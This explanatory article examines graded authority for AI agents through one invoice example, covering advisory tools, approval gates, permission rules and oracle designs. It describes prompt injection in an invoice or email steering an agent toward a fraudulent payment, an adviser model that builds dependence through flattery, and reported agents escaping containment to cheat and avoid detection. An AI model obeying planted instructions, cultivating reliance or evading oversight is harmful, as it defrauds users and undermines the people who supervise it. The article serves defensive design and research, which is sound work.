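# Advisory AI and autonomous agents: graded authority, human approval and independent interruption

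## What is a graded model of authority?

A graded model of authority is a way of designing AI systems with different levels of permission to act. At the lowest level, a system only provides information or recommendations, and a person does everything else. At higher levels, it can take a few kinds of action on its own, or take more consequential ones after a person approves them. Mechanisms outside the system can stop its actions or undo them. The design became relevant in practice when companies began connecting language models, the systems behind chatbots, to software that sends messages, changes files and moves money.

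Researchers do not agree on what an AI agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses a language model directing its own process and tool use. For questions of authority, a simpler definition is enough. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or submits a bank transfer, and a tool call is a single request by the agent to run one. An advisory AI produces information or recommendations but has no means of carrying them out, though it may run on the same model as an agent.

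### Capability and authority

A system's capability is what it is able to do, and its authority is what it has permission to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the oil company ExxonMobil, gives the example of employees who could do a task well alone but still need somebody's approval first.

Their procedure for AI systems has two steps. Reviewers first rate the system's technical capability on five levels, and that rating caps the autonomy it may receive. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, given the possible impact, whether the actions can be undone, who is accountable for mistakes and what safeguards exist. If it isn't, they lower the permitted level. At the bottom level a person invokes every task, and if the risk is too high even there, the application needs a redesign before deployment. A very capable system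 can therefore end up with little freedom, while a simple one can have considerable freedom within tight limits. Zheng and colleagues describe a data engineering agent at the company that rated high on capability but was deliberately held at a lower permitted level by reviewers.

Matching an experienced accounts clerk in skill is not enough to justify giving an agent the clerk's signing rights. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, observes that access rights are only part of what restrains a trusted insider, along with professional duty, supervision and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, and an organisation cannot assume that it will recognise an exceptional case and hold back.

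### The four parts, and one invoice

Suppose a supplier sends a firm an invoice for €4,800, and a clerk asks an AI assistant to pay it. The invoice lists a new bank account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have altered the invoice.

If the firm allows advice only, the assistant can compare the invoice with the order, point out the new account number and recommend a phone call to the supplier, but it cannot pay. The firm might also grant narrow action rights through permission rules. These are standing instructions to allow, ask about or deny a kind of action, and software outside the agent enforces them. One rule could allow the assistant to draft payments, while another could stop it from changing the supplier's stored bank details.

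Sending the money is a consequential action, meaning one that would cause large or hard-to-reverse harm if it were wrong. The design adds an approval gate for such actions, which stops them from proceeding until a reviewer allows them. The last part of the design is independent interruption or reversal. An interrupt halts an action while it is under way, and a reversal restores the earlier state or compensates for the change after the action has taken effect. The mechanism is independent if the agent cannot alter it and it neither relies on what the agent reports nor fails for the same reasons as the agent. A bank's hold on first payments to unfamiliar accounts would qualify, but an assistant's check of its own work would not.

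| Tier | What the assistant does | What the person does | What can stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Reads the invoice, compares it with the order, recommends paying or querying it | Decides, and enters the payment at the bank | The person does not enter it; the assistant has no access to the bank |
| Prepare | Also records the invoice and drafts the payment | Checks the draft and sends it | A rule denies the assistant the sending tool; anyone in accounts can delete the draft |
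| Act after approval | Submits the payment once a person agrees | Approves or refuses this payment | A refusal; software that rejects a payment whose details differ from the approved ones |
| Act within limits | Pays known suppliers at known accounts up to a ceiling, and asks about the rest | Sets the limits, watches, and steps in | The limits; a halt by the person; the bank's hold; afterwards, an attempt to recover the money |

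The new account number puts this invoice outside the limits in the last row, so even at that tier the assistant has to ask.

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) describe a similar case in *AI-GRACE*, a method for deciding what an organisation must build before it deploys an agent. A fictional bank has an assistant that explains customers' bills and helps pay them. The customer reviews each payment in the bank's own interface, outside the assistant's chat. The approval covers one exact payee, account, amount, currency and date, and the payment service checks the approval record before moving any money. If a detail changes, the customer has to approve the payment again. The assistant has no credentials to bypass this check. If the connection times out after the bank has committed the money, the system must reconcile its records instead of paying a second time. Cuneo and colleagues leave it to later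 empirical work to establish whether their method improves real decisions.

### Where the levels come from

Engineers were grading machine control long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the graded levels now used for AI agents to the ten-level scale of automation in that work.

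A single ladder cannot easily describe a machine that does one part of a job alone and has no role in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Each function can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the invoice example, software might fetch the document and match it to the order on its own, propose a decision, and leave the transfer entirely to the clerk. Such software is an advisory AI, however sophisticated its analysis. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that designers should judge automation first by its effect on human performance, because automating a task changes the work left for people as well as removing some of it.

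### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role that remains for the user. Autonomy in their sense is the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement, so it is a choice and does not follow automatically from capability. To make the point they hold the model, the tools and the request constant (the request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI) and vary only what the user does. The invoice can go through the same five roles:

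- As an operator, the clerk runs the job and calls on the agent for pieces of it, such as a summary of the supplier's past invoices. The agent may suggest a step but does not take it until the clerk agrees.
- As a collaborator, the clerk shares the planning and the work. The agent matches the invoice to the order while the clerk phones the supplier, and the clerk can take over the agent's part at any time.
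- As a consultant, the clerk answers questions while the agent leads. Did anyone expect a new account number? The clerk can pause the agent or ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly.
- As an approver, the clerk hears from the agent only when it cannot continue alone, because it lacks a password, has hit a failure or needs sign-off on a consequential action. Here that is the payment.
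- As an observer, the clerk can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent pays without asking.

Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They see a case for using it in sealed test environments and on material so complex that human intervention would introduce errors.

### Recommending and acting

The five roles describe a working relationship well, but they are a poor guide to who controls payments. A payment can wait for the clerk's agreement whether the clerk is an operator or an approver. The two roles differ in how much the agent has done on its own beforehand.

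Cuneo and colleagues grade systems by which actions they may take and whether a human must approve them. At level 0, the system retrieves and presents information. At level 1, it recommends, and a human decides and performs any consequential external action. At level 2, the agent performs such actions with explicit human approval for each one, though it doesn't need permission for each search or draft. At level 3, it carries out a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval, and at level 4, it coordinates broader tasks under supervision.

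Moving from level 1 to level 2 changes the exposure considerably, even though a person decides about every payment at both levels. At level 1, a false instruction hidden in the invoice can mislead the clerk, but it cannot reach the bank through the assistant, which has no connection to it. At level 2 the assistant has that connection, and its payments must pass the approval gate. Level 1 can still cause harm, because flawed advice can degrade the decisions people make with it, as Zheng and colleagues note. Whether advice-only AI is safer overall is an old dispute with its own literature.

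The same level number means different things on different scales. At level 2, the user is a collaborator on Feng and colleagues' scale, the system supports decisions without acting on Zheng and colleagues' scale, and the system acts after approval on Cuneo and colleagues' scale. A vendor's claim that its product runs "at level 2" is therefore uninformative unless the vendor names the scale.

### One agent, several tiers

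A tier applies to an action in a particular setting, not to a model as a whole. The invoice assistant has four grades of authority: it may read the mailbox freely, it may draft payments under a permission rule, it may send money only after approval, and it may not change the supplier's bank details at all.

Companies already work this way, according to the interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). One organisation used autonomous agents to analyse and modernise old software while people kept firm control of high-stakes architectural decisions. In an automotive firm's work on driver assistance, AI had little authority over the overall system architecture, moderate authority over building components, and growing authority over reworking individual modules.

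Part of the reason is that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, list drafts and pending records among the changes that are easy to undo, and payments and final submissions among those that are hard to undo. The clerk's approval makes a payment legitimate but does not make it recoverable. Safin and Balta therefore keep two scales, one for how much the agent does without a person and one for what it can reach. A tool that can send money but runs only when a person triggers it has long reach and little autonomy. A program that scans the mailbox all night and lists overdue invoices has high autonomy and short reach. They consider both workable under strict rules, but have doubts about systems that combine long reach with high autonomy, where people have fewer chances to correct an error.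 Their argument is design reasoning illustrated with public-sector examples, and they do not measure how the two scales are related.

Liu and colleagues also score twelve dimensions of risk separately, including autonomy, authority to act and reversibility. A single high score puts a system in the highest risk class, however low its other scores are. An agent with full authority to execute transactions is therefore in that class even if a person must approve every action.

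The setting can also change while the agent stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent authorised on certain assumptions about market conditions. A severe disruption can invalidate those assumptions overnight, and the agent's authority should then shrink to smaller trades, mandatory approval or recommendations only. Orders already in the queue need a fresh check just before they take effect. Similarly, if the clerk approves an invoice at noon for payment that evening, and the supplier reports at three o'clock that its email has been hacked, the invoice needs another check before it is paid. Shajari tested the mechanism with a simulated broker, which shows that the software can reject an outdated approval in that one domain.

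### Approving and watching

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, distinguishes two arrangements that people often call human oversight. With a person "in the loop", the machine prepares an action but executes it only after the person explicitly approves that action. With a person "on the loop", the machine acts by itself within preset limits, while the person can veto or halt it in real time and audits a sample of its actions afterwards.

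If the clerk must approve an invoice and is at lunch, the invoice waits and the supplier may be paid late. If the clerk only watches, the payment goes out anyway. Because actions in the watching arrangement go ahead unless someone stops them, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* allows it only for actions that are reversible and limited in their consequences. Cuneo and colleagues are more permissive, since their level 3 allows consequential actions within an approved mandate. On the stricter view, even a small routine payment needs approval, unless the firm holds the day's payments until evening so that anyone can still cancel them.

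Approving and watching also require different kinds of attention. An approver needs the details of each request, such as the invoice and account number, and may stop checking closely after many requests, which is known as approval fatigue. A watcher needs an overview of many actions at once and a quick way to stop any one of them.

Approval can also fail because the agent never asks for it. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent told to ask before consequential actions must first recognise which actions are consequential, and it may not do so reliably. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which pauses the work at a fixed step however confident the agent is, from an escalation, which happens only when the agent decides that it needs help. If the assistant sees nothing odd in the new account number, it won't escalate, and the clerk never gets to refuse the payment. A checkpoint before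 the payment reaches the bank pauses it whether or not the assistant notices anything.

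## Is an AI that only gives advice safer?

At the lowest tier, the invoice assistant only advises, and the clerk makes every transfer. People have argued since at least 2012 over whether that arrangement makes AI safe, though mostly about machines far more capable than an invoice assistant.

### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Later writers have mostly responded to an argument Karnofsky (2012) made in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that studied how to give a future superintelligent machine goals compatible with human ones. He thought the institute had overlooked a simpler option, an AI that only gives advice. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change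 the settings or ignore it. He thought a much more intelligent system could work the same way.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as sharing a first step, which is to calculate the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then executes A. A tool instead summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects of A and the alternatives to it. His case for the tool rests on four premises:

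- Programmers can separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out.
- The tool has no goal beyond the calculation, so it has no reason to mislead anyone about the result.
- The person who reads the summary can recognise a mistaken plan before anyone carries it out.
- Tools are useful enough to be the normal form of AI. Karnofsky called this the "default picture", because practically all existing software could run that way.

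Karnofsky thought it likely, though he was not highly confident, that intelligence always splits into separate steps. He also addressed the objection that a system may need more information to score plans well, and that gathering information is itself an action. He suggested that the tool could recommend what to collect, and that its developers could let it skip particular human reviews once experience had shown that those steps worked. This is a rough model of graded authority in which the system starts by giving only advice.

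### Can a person judge the plan?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied later in 2012. The forum post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* summarizes his reply as arguing that tool AI is harder to build than it sounds and is not obviously the way that general AI should or will develop.

Much of the difficulty with advisory AI lies in summarizing the system's reasoning for the user. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, no reader can tell from the sequence how the protein will fold. Yudkowsky argued that requiring understandable plans only moves the problem to how explanations are scored. If the score depends on how good the outcome is, a false explanation that leads the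 user to a good outcome scores well. If it depends on how accurate the user's expectations are, a self-fulfilling gloomy forecast can also score well.

Stuart Armstrong, who has written widely on question-answering AI, argued in *Tools versus agents* that an efficient plan for a large aim would probably be a long series of innocuous steps, such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician. The reader would therefore depend almost entirely on a summary of the plan, and the standard for a good summary would matter as much as an agent's goals. Developers cannot easily teach that standard by having people compare summaries, because nobody knows the true consequences of the plans. They could practise on small problems, but the lessons might not carry over to large ones.

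The premise holds in many ordinary cases because people can test the machine's conclusion without following its reasoning. The clerk can telephone the supplier about the new account number, and a laboratory can make the protein and test it before any patient receives it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that some problems have answers that are easy to check. The premise is weakest when the only evidence about a plan is the machine's own account of it.

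### When the best plan is to let the AI act

*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) argues against the assumption that an AI built only to give advice will remain an adviser. Suppose somebody asks such an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than any of the others. For almost any goal, then, the best plan involves turning the AI into an agent that pursues that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could lead the owners to consult the AI constantly and always do what it recommends.

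Several readers objected that a tool told to do one finite job and stop would do just that. The reply in the discussion was that such an instruction limits what the tool does but not what its plan contains. The discussion left open how far such a toy example applies to real systems.

Whether an AI that only gives advice is safer depends largely on what its score measures. Persuasive wording does not raise the score of a tool that ranks plans by a fixed calculation and reports the ranking. It does raise the score, as do repeat visits, when the score depends on what happens after people read the report. This is partly true of current chatbots, because their developers reward answers that users approve of. Even without tools, such a chatbot lacks the indifference to its audience that Karnofsky attributed to Google Maps.

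Armstrong did find one advantage in tools. An agent could start on a plan that begins with a series of murders, whereas people following a tool's advice would stop after the first or second. But the plans that get through this filter are the ones people don't want to stop until it is too late. In *Tools versus agents*, he rated the tool only slightly safer than an unrestrained agent.

### Gwern's two claims

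Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, doubted that tools would remain the normal form of AI even if they were safer. The first reason is economic. People want the job done, and advice about the job is a substitute. A human step also limits the speed of everything around it. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person, so regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change without ending the pressure for it. (Measured differences in productivity have their own section below.)

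Gwern's second claim is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question or when to consult an outside database should learn more from the same resources than one that passively receives its inputs. Similarly, a medical trial that checks its results as they arrive often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can act as a tool by only communicating whenever other actions would not help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to only communicate.

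The two arguments support different grants of authority. Most of the actions in Gwern's second argument take place inside the computation or consist of looking things up, so it supports letting the invoice assistant search the mailbox and decide how long to examine a document. Only the economic argument supports connecting the assistant to the bank. This distinction is harder to draw in science, where a system may learn most from experiments that change something in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reply in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system can design good experiments from its predictions alone and leave people to run them.

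Gwern also questions Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps. It doesn't control any vehicles, but so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Although each driver can ignore the route, the combined effect is close to that of a system that steers cars.

### The forecast after fourteen years

The default picture has failed as a forecast of what companies would build. Chatbots that only answered questions did come first, which counts somewhat in Karnofsky's favour. By 2023, however, a commenter on the forum post about his prediction thought that Gwern's was proving more accurate, because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. In January 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs was "irresistible", and that the abilities of agents had grown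 exponentially. Yudkowsky had given an early reason to expect this, which was that most software never offers suggestions; a car, for example, applies stability control without asking its driver.

Karnofsky's technical premise, that developers can separate calculation from execution, has held up better than his forecast. Developers still do this whenever they run the same language model with or without tools. Permission rules and approval gates depend on that separation.

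The spread of agents is evidence of demand for them, but it doesn't show whether AI that only gives advice is safer. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents broke out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. An AI without tools could not have taken those actions itself. But harm from bad advice rarely produces an incident report, because a person acts on the advice and usually gets the blame. Counting incidents would therefore make advisory systems look safer than they are.

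### Oracles

Other researchers accepted that an advisory system might have goals and tried to make it safe anyway. They call such a system an oracle. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky considered the oracle different from his own idea because it starts from a confined agent.

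The danger is that an oracle rewarded for correct answers can earn more reward by changing the world than by understanding it. Gwern lists two of Bostrom's worries about this, that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or that it might use its answers to simplify events so they are easier to predict.

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs against this in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). One is the counterfactual oracle, which receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a firm asks on Monday for Friday's exchange rate. A random device occasionally seals the answer before anyone sees it, and on Friday the software compares the sealed answer with the real rate and assigns the reward. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. It therefore has no incentive to word its answers to influence readers. The method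 suits questions whose answers will become known anyway, but it is of little use for a question such as how to design a new drug, because that answer can be checked only if somebody acts on it.

The other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list of answers that people have written in advance. It has little room to manipulate anyone, and it cannot propose anything its users had not already thought of.

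### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues are trying to build Scientist AI, a predictor that never acquires goals. In the design they described in 2025, one part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. They proposed three uses: helping human scientists, helping to build more advanced AI safely, and checking the actions of agents. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of various harms, and the system blocks the action if the risk exceeds a limit that people have set.

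In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the proposal into a formal argument with two main design requirements. The first is that developers convert most of the training text into records of who claimed what. A suspicious invoice would enter the data as "this document claims that the supplier's account number is X", and the predictor would separately estimate whether the account really belongs to the supplier. This is meant to let the system explain human statements, including lies and expressions of desire, without learning to imitate them.

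The second requirement is consequence invariance: training must never reward or select a predictor for the effects its answers have in the world. This rules out training on users' approval and, less obviously, keeping whichever version performed best after release. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Separate code that people can audit withholds any answer whose estimated risk of harm is too far above that of giving no answer.

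The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, counted before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If, for example, one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training contains no signal that favours such coordination. They have not measured either quantity, so the bound depends on those arguments being right.

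The argument covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not misuse, honest mistakes, hostile inputs or the safety of agents built around the predictor. The paper also lists what converting the training data must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says that experiments to test those assumptions have only been proposed.

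LawZero has raised money faster than it has produced results. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the check on other companies' agents. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, and in September Canada and Germany promised it up to CAD 300 million. The experiments listed on LawZero's research page include tests of whether existing language models can detect tampering with their internal activity, but these are not trials of Scientist AI. A working guard would also have to keep up with the agents it judges, and critics doubt that it will be ready in time.

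### Control lost through an advice channel

Oracle designs limit what a system can say, but people also change how much they rely on its advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this change mathematically. Adam Oberman, who also co-authored both Scientist AI papers, gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later cannot find the way alone.

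In the model, a person and an adviser interact in rounds. The main variable is ε, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. With probability ε the person does what the message directs, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. An adviser whom everyone ignores has an ε of 0. At 1, the adviser is in effect an agent that acts through the person. After each round, reliance changes as follows:

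ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

The term η measures how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches its maximum.

The adviser's reward is the person's approval. In each round it either answers as helpfully as possible or "cultivates", which means sending a slightly less useful message that builds dependence, for example through flattery. Cultivating lowers approval by c in that round but raises it later, because people who already defer to an adviser question it less and rate it higher. Each cultivating message adds η units of reliance, and each unit raises approval by α in every later round. The adviser's objective weights each round by γ relative to the one before. If reliance does not fade, cultivating earns more total weighted approval over a long relationship whenever γ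 is greater than c / (αη + c).

Oberman considers a case with α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at about 0.909, and sets γ at 0.95. For a new user, one cultivating message lowers the adviser's reward by 0.1 and raises reliance by 0.01. In a session of 15 rounds, the extra approval over the 14 rounds after the first adds up to about 0.097 after discounting. This is less than the 0.1 lost, so the best policy is always to answer. Adding a sixteenth round, with nothing else changed, brings the total to about 0.102 and makes cultivating worthwhile. With no limit on length, the formulas imply 64 cultivating messages in a row, after which the person follows the advice about 47 per cent of the time. If γ is 0.99, the adviser keeps cultivating until the person follows the advice about 90 per cent of the time.

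Oberman measures a person's power by the results they can guarantee for themselves regardless of what the adviser says. The main theorem on power states that as ε rises, this guarantee shrinks or stays the same, whatever the person's goals. The theorem assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, which is realistic for a system that produces text.

A test at launch misses this process. Suppose an evaluator certifies that no single answer can shift a new user's behaviour by more than ε, which starts near zero. The certificate is correct, and the same check against the current ε would pass in every later round, even as ε rises. This is because no message can move people further than they are currently inclined to follow. A stricter limit on each answer would not help, since a message can build reliance without shifting behaviour in that round by recommending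 exactly what the person already intended to do. Oberman proves that no limit calculated only from the starting level of reliance, ignoring how long the relationship lasts, can rule out an almost total loss of control later.

Two remedies help in the model. A cap on reliance, enforced from outside the conversation, limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose, but the general formula is useful only if the cap is below 1 − γ, or 5 per cent in the example. It is also unclear how anyone would enforce such a cap, since reliance is a habit. Wiping the adviser's memory after 15 rounds or fewer removes its incentive to cultivate reliance. Neither remedy undoes harm from earlier advice, and both sacrifice some of the benefit of a good adviser that knows its user.

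The model is deliberately simplified and contains no data about real users. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a strange recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. A predictor trained as Bengio and colleagues propose would not be rewarded for approval, so it would have no incentive to cultivate its users. They could still lose the skill of working without it, which Oberman notes can happen even when the adviser has no such incentive.

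### How well people decide with AI advice

Experiments more directly test the premise that a person catches the machine's mistakes. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

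The losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, while results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. This is a difficulty for tool AI, which leaves decisions to people and is supposed to remain safe as the AI becomes more capable than they are.

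The finding is weaker as evidence about disasters because the experiments mostly scored average performance. A person who overrules some good advice may still be worth having if they also stop one ruinous mistake. Other experiments test whether reviewers do stop harmful actions. The pooled studies date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the models now in use. More recent evidence concerns deference more than accuracy. Oberman cites a 2026 analysis of conversations with AI that found measurable amounts of deference.

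In Gwern's account of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, the human role shrank over time. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings beforehand. A clerk with a better-informed assistant has one advantage over those players, because the clerk can call the supplier and may learn something the assistant doesn't know.

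## How is an agent kept to a narrow set of actions?

Once a firm lets the invoice assistant do more than advise, it has to decide which actions to allow and how to restrict the assistant to them. Computer security has long used the principle of least privilege, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes as giving every program and every user the smallest set of rights that the job requires. The main benefit is that an accident or error can do less damage. An assistant that only records invoices would have access to the invoice mailbox and the accounting system, but not to payroll or the bank.

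Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend the same principle for AI systems. They would first ask whether the task needs a particular tool. If it does, they would consider every action the tool makes possible, including harmful ones, and use permissions to restrict the tool as far as feasible.

### Why agents strain the principle

Developers can list in advance the rights a payroll program needs, because it does the same job every month, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent only needs to search the mailbox. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's workplace chat, so the agent also needs to read emails and post messages. One of those emails contains a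 planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. Both the legitimate request for more access and the malicious one reach the agent as text it reads while working.

Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give agents every tool their role might need from the start, whatever the current task. Tools the task does not need still give an attacker more to exploit.

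Asking a model to choose the permissions is not reliable either. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive or unused ones. Making such a model more cautious would reduce the excess permissions but cause it to leave out more of those the task needs.

Sometimes no single set of permissions is the smallest. The assistant might be able to look up a supplier's address with either of two permissions, one of which also gives access to the firm's contracts and the other to its staff calendars. Neither is narrower, so somebody has to decide which exposure matters less. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that where Google's documentation lists several permissions for one function, any of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer.

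### One payment and the layers that can refuse it

Suppose the fraudulent invoice contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant obeys it by issuing a tool call to pay €4,800 to the new account. The call includes the payee, the account number and the amount. The assistant's credentials, its sandbox or a permission rule could each stop the payment.

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of access. Without a credential for the bank, the assistant cannot make payments, whatever its reasoning. Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. Each OAuth token covers certain scopes, such as reading contacts or starting transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a type of operation, not the particular operation the user wanted. A token for transfers allows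 payments to a fraudster as well as to a supplier, and anyone who steals the token can use it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the risk of theft by giving the agent only a temporary session token. Separate software holds the user's real credentials and checks each call before attaching them to it.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files a program can open and which network addresses it can reach. It matters most for agents that run code, because a short script can often do a tool's job without calling the tool. If the sandbox only permits connections to the mail server and the accounting system, no script can reach the bank. If it also permits connections to the bank, it cannot block bad payments while allowing good ones.

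A permission rule can check the details of each call, such as whether a payment is going to an account on file, because the software that enforces the rule sees those details. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a rule that allowed payments only to known payees, using banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The rule blocked the seven attacker-directed calls that the models made. It also refused one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 per cent. The attacks had not succeeded against either model even without the rule, so in this small test the rule reduced task completion with no measured security gain.

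In addition to rules on the call itself, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting how much data a tool returns to the model and how much authority an agent can pass on to a helper agent. The invoice assistant may need to know whether the account holds enough money, but it does not need the full bank statement.

These restrictions work only if every call goes through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a system to check every access to every object, and to update any saved decision when someone's authority changes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their own system cannot monitor tools built into the agent when it runs as a separate program between the agent and outside tools.

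### When several rules match

Rules that allow, ask about or deny an action can conflict, because one action can have several effects at once.

| What the assistant tries to do | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email a supplier about a missing order number | Allow messages to known suppliers | The email goes out |
| Email the same supplier a bank statement | Allow messages to known suppliers; ask before sharing financial records | The email waits for the clerk |
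| Pay the new account on the invoice | Ask before any payment; deny payments to accounts not on file | The software refuses |
| Delete the invoice from the mailbox | None | Depends on the default |

In each case the strictest matching rule decides. Whoever allowed messages to suppliers was probably not thinking about bank statements, so that permission should not override a rule written specifically for bank statements. Wrongful refusals are also easier to notice than wrongful permissions, which may go undetected for months, because a refusal interrupts someone's work and soon draws a complaint. Saltzer and Schroeder used this argument to justify denying access by default.

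The drawback is that nobody can make an exception by adding a permissive rule. To pay one new supplier, the firm has to change the denial rule itself, which is slower but also harder to do by accident.

Existing systems apply the idea differently. Shi and colleagues' system blocks any call that no rule covers. Within each layer of rules, it checks those that forbid a call before those that allow it, but a task-specific rule cannot block a call that the organisation's standing policy explicitly allows. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a system in which the strictest rule always applies and doubtful cases go to the user.

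When Shi and colleagues' software blocks a call, by default it tells the agent why and suggests trying other tools or arguments. This keeps useful work going, but it may also lead the agent to look for another way to do something the user did not want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that people need a way to say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

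### Instructions in the prompt

The firm could instead write "never pay a new account without asking" in the assistant's instructions. The model reads that sentence along with its other input, including the invoice. It may lose track of the instruction during a long job, misjudge whether an account is new, or follow planted text that contradicts the instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting.

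Adding instructions can even backfire. The *aiAuthZ* test included a defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text and tells the model not to obey instructions in it. With spotlighting, one of the two models made the attacker's payment in two of 20 trials, compared with none when it had no defence. Twenty trials are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a model can disobey a warning in its prompt.

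A rule in software outside the agent consistently allows or blocks a given call, whatever the model has read. However, it expresses what a user wants much less precisely. Permission to pay suppliers does not mean that the clerk using the agent wants a particular invoice paid today. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems keep what an agent may do distinct from what its user intended. Instructions are still needed to convey that intent.

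### From tool names to consequences

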